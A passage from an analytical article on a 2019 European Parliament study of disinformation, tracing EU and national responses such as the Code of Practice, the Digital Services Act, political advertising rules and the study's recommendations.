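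In February 2017, the Italian senator Adele Gambaro introduced a cruder bill. It would have fined people up to €5,000 for publishing "false, exaggerated or tendentious" news online, with prison sentences if the news caused public alarm. Much ordinary political argument is tendentious. The bill exempted online journalism, so a blogger could have been punished for an exaggeration that a newspaper could legally publish on its site. It lapsed before the election of March 2018.

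### Older election rules

Some states already had rules against campaign falsehoods in any medium. In Poland, a candidate can ask a court to ban untrue campaign material and order a correction. The court has 24 hours to decide, and an appeal takes about as long. A ruling after polling day is of little use to the candidate, but these deadlines leave hardly any time to gather evidence. In July 2019, five months after the study came out, the European Court of Human Rights found in *Brzeziński v. Poland* that Polish courts had breached freedom of expression by treating a local candidate's criticism of officials as lies and ordering him to apologise.

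Portugal regulates advertising instead, so no judge has to decide what is true. After the authorities officially announce an election date, parties may not use commercial advertising, except for short notices giving the party's name and the details of an event. The rule works when a platform sells advertisements to registered parties, but it doesn't cover unpaid posts, and someone can evade it by using a front organisation. Because of this weakness, the study discusses public issue advertising, its wider category for paid messages on politically charged subjects.

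### Cooperation and preparation

In November 2018 President Macron announced that Facebook would let French officials examine how it handled hate speech. Bayer and her co-authors treat the agreement as a step towards co-regulation. The officials reported in May 2019 that they had seen no confidential information because they had no legal power to demand it. They recommended that a regulator supervise a platform's systems rather than individual posts, which is close to the study's own position. Their experience also shows why voluntary access is a poor basis for supervision, since the company chose what to show them.

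Sweden's policy of "psychological defence", which dates from the Cold War, aims to help the public recognise and resist foreign influence. Before the election of September 2018, the country's civil contingencies agency trained thousands of officials and sent every household a leaflet on preparing for crisis or war, which included advice on checking information. In 2022 the government opened a separate Psychological Defence Agency. This approach restricts nobody's speech, but it depends on citizens trusting the authorities to tell them what manipulation looks like. That makes it a poor model for Hungary in 2018, when the government was the main source of manipulation.

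### The EU's Disinformation Review

The EU had itself tried naming outlets that spread disinformation. In 2015 its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), set up a task force to respond to Russian disinformation. The task force published a weekly Disinformation Review on a website called EUvsDisinfo, listing articles and the outlets that had carried them.

The study's criticism of the Review is based on an information request by Alberto Alemanno, one of the study's co-authors. In 2017, he asked the EEAS for its definition of disinformation and its rules for choosing partners and cases. The EEAS first replied that it had no such documents. It later explained that it included messages that were false and matched usual pro-Kremlin messaging, and that it chose its partners case by case. It added that a listing did not mean the outlet had intended to deceive.

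In March 2018 Alemanno took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Alemanno, Brogi and colleagues argued in *Is the EU Disinformation Review Compliant with EU Law?* that the Review breached freedom of expression and the right to good administration. It branded publishers "disinforming outlets" without warning or hearing them, and the page for reporting mistakes was only in English. Alemanno and colleagues wanted the EEAS to publish its method and give publishers a right of reply, or else close the Review. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a finding on the complaint.

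Alemanno took part in the dispute, so the study is not an independent source on it, but the EEAS's replies support the study's main point. If a listing implies nothing about intent, the task force was using the word "disinformation" differently from the study, the Expert Group and the Commission.

A dispute with three Dutch publishers showed what could happen without a procedure. The Review had listed articles by the regional newspaper *De Gelderlander* and the websites GeenStijl and The Post Online. After the publishers complained, the task force removed all three items on 8 March 2018. In a notice reprinted in Lead Stories' *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (2018), it conceded that *De Gelderlander*'s article had been "wrongly included". The Dutch parliament had just voted for a motion to abolish the EUvsDisinfo site. According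 to DutchNews.nl (2018), the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, had at first supported EUvsDisinfo but gave way. Three withdrawals are a small share of the more than 3,500 examples the site said it had exposed, as reported by European Interest. However, the site's error rate can't be inferred from them, because most publishers on the list were unlikely to hire lawyers in Brussels or The Hague.

The site continued after the dispute, and the EEAS was still publishing reports there in 2024. *The EU's FIMI Turn* (Proto, Lamoso-González and Bouza García, 2025) describes how the service came to present its work as a fight against "foreign information manipulation and interference". The new term emphasises conduct, much like the study's "aggressive informational practices". But "foreign" excludes national governments, which, according to the study, are more dangerous than foreign senders.

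### The Code of Practice in 2018 and 2019

The Code of Practice on Disinformation stands at the self-regulatory end of the scale, though the companies did not act spontaneously. In April 2018 the Commission called for a code and let it be known that it might legislate if the results were poor. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations presented one in September. It had 15 commitments under five headings:

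- cutting off advertising income to sites that spread disinformation;
- labelling political advertisements and showing who paid for them, with some effort towards doing the same for issue advertising;
- acting against fake accounts and undisclosed bots;
- helping users to find reliable sources and to see why an advertisement had reached them;
- supporting research, including access to data.

Signatories could choose the commitments that suited their services. The Commission had convened a Sounding Board of media organisations, consumer groups, fact-checkers and academics to comment on the draft, and the board rejected the result. It found no common approach, no means of enforcement and no measurable objectives for judging whether a company had complied, and concluded that the text was not self-regulation.

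The study finds in chapter 3 that the platforms had stayed within their comfort zone, but in chapter 4 it calls the Code's principles commendable. These judgements are compatible, because a company can promise sensible things it already does, and the Code's own annex was largely a list of existing company policies. Still, chapter 3 suggests that the EU should legislate, while chapter 4 could easily reassure a legislator who would rather wait.

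The study objects that the Code did not provide for notice or appeal when a platform labelled people's content or accounts as disinformation or pushed them down in its rankings. Alemanno had made the same complaint about the EEAS, but the platforms' decisions affect far more people. The study also notes that Facebook's first report under the Code, from January 2019, did not cover data protection or micro-targeting. Facebook had not necessarily broken a commitment, because the Code set no limit on the personal data that advertisers could use to select an audience, even though this practice had set off the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

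The study could cover only the first few months of the Code of Practice. Later reports under the Code contained many more numbers but had much the same weakness as the German reports. Facebook, for instance, said it had disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019. This was a worldwide figure, and nobody could tell whether it was a success without knowing how many fake accounts remained or how many had been involved in European politics.

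### From voluntary promises to audits

The Commission largely agreed with the critics in its September 2020 assessment. It said the Code had made platforms more open about their policies, but found that they applied it unevenly across countries and services, that key terms lacked common definitions, and that outsiders still could not get the data to check the companies' claims. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors called the Code a "pioneering framework" that had not achieved its aim of holding platforms to account, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors points to shortcomings in the European action plan*.

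A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 initial signatories, 44 commitments and 128 more detailed measures. Signatories now had to report against set indicators for each country, which answered an important criticism from the Sounding Board. The new Code also created a permanent task force, which the Commission chairs. Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking organisation that signed the Code, quotes the rule that the task force decides by consensus. A platform could therefore help block a measure it disliked. Because the Commission chaired the task force and new legislation supported the Code, the Code had moved towards the middle of the study's scale.

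Membership remained voluntary. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022, left in May 2023. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and withdrew from the Code's fact-checking commitments. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the Code as a code of conduct under the DSA, which was to give its commitments some legal weight from 1 July.

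Since that date, the independent auditors who examine the largest platforms each year must also check whether signatories have kept their commitments. This is the first outside test of the kind the Sounding Board had asked for. But auditors check only the commitments a company has signed, so companies have an incentive to sign fewer. The Commission can consider an unexplained refusal to join when it decides whether a platform has dealt with its risks properly, which gives companies some reason to stay in the Code.

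X, formerly Twitter, was still subject to the law after it left the Code. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, partly because its advertisement archive was inadequate. On the day of the fine, the Commission also accepted binding commitments from TikTok about its own archive. Disclosing advertisers, one of the Code's original voluntary commitments, was by then a legal duty enforceable by fines.

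Public access to what platforms report is still contested, and the Commission sometimes blocks it. When a journalist asked for X's first annual risk assessment, the Commission refused, citing the company's commercial interests and the open investigation. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* that the Ombudsman ruled against the refusal in May 2026, because the DSA sets a timetable for publishing such reports whether or not the Commission has finished assessing them.

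## The recommendations, later EU law and the study's reception

Bayer and her co-authors want legislators to set platforms' duties, rather than letting platforms choose which ones to accept, as the Code of Practice did. Their main idea is that a platform should not be liable for what its users post, but should be responsible for its own conduct: how its algorithms rank posts, what it does with personal data, how it sells advertising and whether it tolerates fake accounts.

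### Liability for posts, responsibility for conduct

Bayer (2019) explains the reasoning more fully in *Between Anarchy and Censorship*, a CEPS paper published three months after the study. Bayer argues that only a law can limit freedom of expression, that the limit must be necessary in a democratic society, and that only courts may enforce it. A company that deletes posts to avoid a fine provides none of these safeguards. To avoid overburdening the courts, Bayer would let complaints commissions or press boards decide first, with a right of appeal to a judge.

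The case for holding platforms responsible starts from their control over how widely a message travels and who sees it, even though they don't write the posts. They also hold more personal data than most banks or hospitals, and Bayer points out that banks, law firms and medical services have long had to keep such data confidential. Rules on illegal content don't address large numbers of bots whose individual posts are all lawful.

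Ranking is also a decision about content. If an algorithm recommends a defamatory post to a million people, most of the harm comes from the recommendation, which is the platform's own conduct. Bayer and her co-authors have some reason to find the case law on this unclear.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a host loses its exemption from liability if it plays an "active role", for instance by optimising how sellers' offers appear or by promoting them. Every social network optimises how posts appear, so none would qualify for the exemption on a broad reading of the ruling.

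Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights concern readers' comments on news sites. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the court accepted that a news portal was liable for threats and hateful comments under an article about a ferry company, although it had removed them on the day the victim's lawyers complained. The court said that it was not ruling on social media. In *MTE and Index v. Hungary* (2016), it found that Hungary had breached freedom of expression by holding two sites liable for vulgar comments about a property business. The judgments are compatible if liability depends on how serious the comments are. But then a website has to judge seriousness quickly and by itself, a task that Bayer and her co-authors want to keep away from private companies.

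Later EU law is mostly consistent with the study's position. In 2021 the Court of Justice held in a case about YouTube that a host does not lose its exemption merely because it uses automated indexing and recommendation. The DSA then kept the exemption and added duties of conduct. In *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Keller and Barata describe the regulation as an overhaul that preserves the key ideas of the E-Commerce Directive.

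In December 2025, the Court of Justice reopened the question through data protection law in *Russmedia*. Someone had posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on a Romanian marketplace site, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The Court ruled that the marketplace was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, should have checked such sensitive material before publishing it, and could not rely on the hosting exemption. The study recommends both strict data protection and immunity for users' posts, but does not address the risk that the first could undo the second. Many political falsehoods are about named people, and political opinions count as sensitive data. If courts apply *Russmedia* to social networks, platforms will have a new reason to screen lawful posts.

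### Notice-and-notice

For illegal posts, Bayer and her co-authors prefer notice-and-notice, in which the host forwards a complaint to the person who posted the content instead of removing the post at once. That person can take the post down or defend it, and if the two sides still disagree, a court or another independent body decides. The host never has to decide whether a post is legal, so it has no reason to delete when in doubt.

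Canada has used this system for copyright complaints since 2015. It kept material online, but some rights holders used the forwarded notices to demand money from internet subscribers, and parliament banned such demands in 2018. For election falsehoods, the main weakness is that exchanging letters takes too long to help two days before a vote. The procedure also relies on an identifiable person receiving the notice. An operator with a thousand fake accounts can ignore the notice or reply that every account is genuine.

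Like notice-and-notice, the DSA lets users contest complaints about their content, but usually only after the content has been removed. A host that receives a valid complaint must decide on it promptly and give the user reasons for any restriction. The user can then appeal to the platform and to an outside dispute body. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 is closer to the study's model, but its protection covers only news organisations. A very large platform must normally give a news organisation 24 hours to reply before suspending its content for breaching the platform's terms.

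### The list of proposals

The study groups its recommendations by whether they rely on existing law, amend it or require a new instrument. Better enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, needs no new legislation. The study also recommends amending the E-Commerce Directive to define platform providers as a separate category, which the EU has since done in a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Creating an EU electoral authority would require a new instrument.

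Besides the DSA and the Media Freedom Act, the most relevant later law is a 2024 regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

| Proposal in 2019 | Closest EU measure by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Repository of political and public issue advertisements | DSA archives of all advertisements on the largest platforms; the 2024 regulation also provides for a joint EU repository of political ones |
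| Ban on bots placing such advertisements | None, but sponsors must identify themselves |
| "Influencer" label for accounts | None, but paid political messages need a label |
| Strict data protection | GDPR, with limits on political targeting |
| User control of feeds | The largest platforms must offer a feed that does not use profiling |
| EU electoral authority | None |
| Civic education | Guidance and funding |
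| European media service | None |
| Criminal rule on aggressive informational practices | None |

### Who decides what is political?

Bayer and her co-authors want the same transparency for public issue advertising as for party advertising, but they don't want platforms to decide which subjects are politically charged. Someone has to decide, though, and the alternatives have problems too. A legislator's list of subjects would soon be out of date, and an authority that ruled on each advertisement would be slow and, under some governments, partisan.

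The 2024 regulation defines political advertising as messages by or for political actors, and any other message that is "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or legislation. The sponsor must declare whether an advertisement is political, and the company selling the space must deal with declarations that are plainly wrong. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidance to support implementation of Regulation* (2025) records that the Commission issued guidelines on identifying political advertisements two days before the rules took full effect. That left companies very little time to use them. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) calls the definition broad and notes that it applies to any medium and to sponsors based anywhere. It therefore covers billboards like those of the Hungarian government.

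It would not clearly cover the Russian advertisements for and against Beyoncé, because someone would have to show that they were designed to influence votes or laws. The DSA handles such cases better because it requires archives of every advertisement on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, including who paid and the main targeting criteria, so nobody has to decide what is political before recording it. This is simpler than the study's special repository, although buyers could still hide their identity by giving a false name.

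Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the new rules applied, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both objected to the broad definition of political advertising or to legal uncertainty. Meta's ban includes advertising on social issues, so it affects charities as well as parties. Google also removed the EU countries from its searchable archive of political advertisements, which made past campaigns harder to study.

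The withdrawal brought back the problem the study wanted to avoid, because a platform that bans political advertising has to decide which advertisements are political. Researchers from KU Leuven and New York University had earlier examined 33.8 million Facebook advertisements. They found that Facebook was wrong in 83% of the cases where it judged an advertisement that the buyer had not declared as political.

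It is uncertain how removing political advertisements affects elections. New candidates without followers lose a cheap way to become known, which matters little to a prime minister who already has a large audience. The American experiment with removing the advertisements detected no effect, but both main candidates in that election were already famous.

The proposed ban on bots placing advertisements seems unnecessary if buyers have to identify themselves. Ordinary campaigns use software to buy advertising space, so a literal ban would affect them too, and a hidden buyer could still hire a person to place the advertisements.

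### Neutral feeds and reliable sources

The study recommends that platforms treat viewpoints neutrally and that their feeds favour reliable sources and a diversity of views. Bayer repeats two of these aims in consecutive recommendations, writing that platforms "must not apply viewpoint discrimination" and that their algorithms should "foster diversity".

These aims are compatible if neutrality refers to the reasons for a ranking. A platform could favour outlets that name their owners, correct mistakes and separate news from advertising, whatever their politics. But the results would be neutral only if such outlets were spread evenly across the political spectrum, and in many countries they are not. A party whose supporters mostly read anonymous websites would lose reach and call it discrimination. Diversity is even harder to reconcile with neutrality, because an algorithm must classify posts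 by viewpoint before it can add missing viewpoints to a feed.

Broadcasting regulators have faced this tension for decades under impartiality rules, but they supervise a limited number of edited programmes. A feed differs for every user and changes by the minute. The study borrows the broadcasting principle without explaining how anyone would measure compliance.

The study's proposal to give users control of their feeds avoids the question of neutrality by letting each person choose. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling. In October 2025, shortly before a Dutch general election, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make users' choice of that option permanent in the Netherlands, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled feed.

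Giving users more control over their feeds may make what they see less reliable, though. In a three-month experiment that began before the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms but saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Each proposal can be defended on its own, but a platform that carried out all of them would have to decide which took priority, and the 2019 study does not rank them.

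### Accounts and personal data

In 2019 Bayer used the word "influencer" for political parties, NGOs and communication agencies, and wanted platforms to label them, along with bots and trolls, so that readers could tell organisations from private citizens. Today most people would take it to mean individuals who earn money from their followers. The 2024 regulation covers these individuals when someone pays them for a political message, which is roughly what happened with Georgescu's promoters on TikTok. It doesn't cover, and probably shouldn't cover, a popular user who supports a candidate without being paid.

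To apply the label, platforms would need to know who is behind each account. Bayer proposes that they use technical means to verify that individual people registered the accounts. This would conflict with strict data protection if Facebook collected everyone's passport, and an activist in an authoritarian country may have good reasons to hide their identity. Confirming that a user is a real person without revealing their name would reduce the conflict. The EU's digital identity wallet, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, allows pseudonyms, so the technical obstacle is smaller than it was in 2019.

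EU law on targeting has moved much closer to the study's recommendations. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* presents the 2024 regulation partly as a response to advanced targeting techniques. Online political advertisers may use personal data only if the person provided it and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions.

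The Commission had itself used the practice. In September 2023 it advertised its proposal on detecting child abuse material to Dutch users of X chosen by their political and religious interests. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions, found in December 2024 that this had been unlawful. No election was involved, which supports the study's decision to look beyond party advertising.

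The EU made much less progress on tracking in general. In 2019 legislators were still negotiating the ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission had proposed in 2017 to replace a 2002 directive on cookies and confidential communications. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The GDPR and the 2002 directive still apply.

### The criminal rule

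Bayer and her co-authors warn that restricting content may do more harm than disinformation does, but they also propose a criminal rule against aggressive informational practices. The rule is consistent with their warning when applied to fake accounts, because using them is a matter of conduct. But a court would have to judge an advertisement's message to decide whether it is "divisive", so the warning applies to that part of their proposal.

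An offence limited to fake accounts would still have practical problems. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, and none of them has stood trial in the United States. Prosecutors can much more easily bring people in their own country to trial, and in the countries of most concern in the study, those people might be the government's critics. The EU also could not easily require member states to create such an offence. The treaties let it set minimum rules for a list of serious cross-border crimes. Disinformation is not on the list, and national governments can extend it only unanimously. In December 2021 the Commission asked them to add hate speech and hate crime, but four years later they had not agreed.

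The EU has turned instead to sanctions, which are in some ways harsher. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it banned the broadcaster RT, which Bayer (2024) describes in *Digital Media Regulation within the European Union* as a propaganda channel financed by the Russian state. In December 2025 the member states' governments froze the assets of Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels, citing his appearances on pro-Russian programmes and his claims about the war. People on the sanctions list can go to court afterwards, but no judge hears the case first, whereas the study's criminal rule would have required a trial.

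### Authorities, schools and media

The study's proposed electoral authority would bypass governments that benefit from manipulation. Parliament voted in May 2022 for a European Electoral Authority, mainly to administer European elections with a new EU-wide constituency, but the member states have not adopted the plan. National authorities largely enforce the political advertising rules, so the study's concern about such governments remains. But the Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, so a government cannot easily shield a campaign on Facebook, although it may be able to shield one on billboards.

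*The Role of the European Union in Protecting Democracy through Legislation* points out that the EU can pass laws protecting democracy under Article 114 of its treaty, which concerns the internal market. This weakens the objection that elections are a matter for the member states, at least for rules on companies that sell services across borders. Article 114 gives the EU no similar power over schools, so the study's call for civic education depends on national governments, including those that least want voters to be sceptical.

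No European media service has appeared. The Media Freedom Act, which has applied in full since August 2025, is meant to protect the independence of existing public broadcasters and requires governments to disclose how they spend their advertising money. It therefore addresses the Hungarian case more directly than most of the platform rules recommended in the study would have. Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the Act in 2024. The Act had applied in full for only eight months when Fidesz lost power, which is too short a time to credit it with the result.

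The European Commission (2025) promised a further "strategic framework", the European Democracy Shield, and published it that November. It includes plans for a centre to coordinate work against manipulation, a network of fact-checkers and more support for media literacy. The Shield is a policy programme and creates no new duties for platforms, so it resembles the study's softer proposals on education and journalism.

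### Influence and reception

Later EU law has much in common with the study, but this does not show that the study influenced it. The French officials who visited Facebook recommended supervising platforms' systems in the same year, the Sounding Board had asked for measurable duties in 2018, and the hosting exemption was already 19 years old. The European Parliament's *Report on foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union* (2022) refers collectively to studies requested by its special committee on the subject, but these do not include the 2019 study, which the LIBE committee requested. A member may still have used the study without citing it.

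The study seems to have received no extended review, which is usual for a parliamentary study. It also circulated as an HEC Paris research paper. Scholars have used it mainly for its definition of disinformation, as ERGA and Ó Fathaigh and colleagues did. Its recommendations have received much less scrutiny than the definition, although they are more open to criticism.

Three of the six authors, Bayer, Szakács and Uszkiewicz, also worked on the April update by Bayer, Holznagel and colleagues (2021), while Alemanno, Bárd and Bitiukova did not. The new title added "democratic processes" to the rule of law. The new team gave more attention to the psychology of manipulation and to resilience, and aimed to create a "structured informational ecosystem" that would promote democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights. This goal is more ambitious than asking platforms to be neutral, and it makes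 it more important who does the structuring.

In her 2024 book, Bayer continues in this direction, arguing that the state, and to some extent the EU, has a positive duty to secure media freedom and pluralism, and that the platform age calls for a different approach from the last century's. She also thinks that Twitter's departure from the Code substantially weakened the DSA's system of co-regulation. This is a less confident view of voluntary commitments than the study took when it praised the Code's principles. Unlike the study, the book drew reviews. Katsirea (2025) wrote one for the *Journal of Media Law*, and Shao (2026), in *Judit Bayer, Digital Media Regulation Within the European Union*, called the book the first comprehensive work of its kind on the laws the EU completed between 2020 and 2024.

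Bayer's 2025 thesis for the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, *A nyilvános diskurzus jogi keretrendszerének átalakulása* ("The transformation of the legal framework of public discourse"), starts from the same problem as the 2019 study, the power of private platforms over what people see. Since that study, she has given the state a larger role in solving it.
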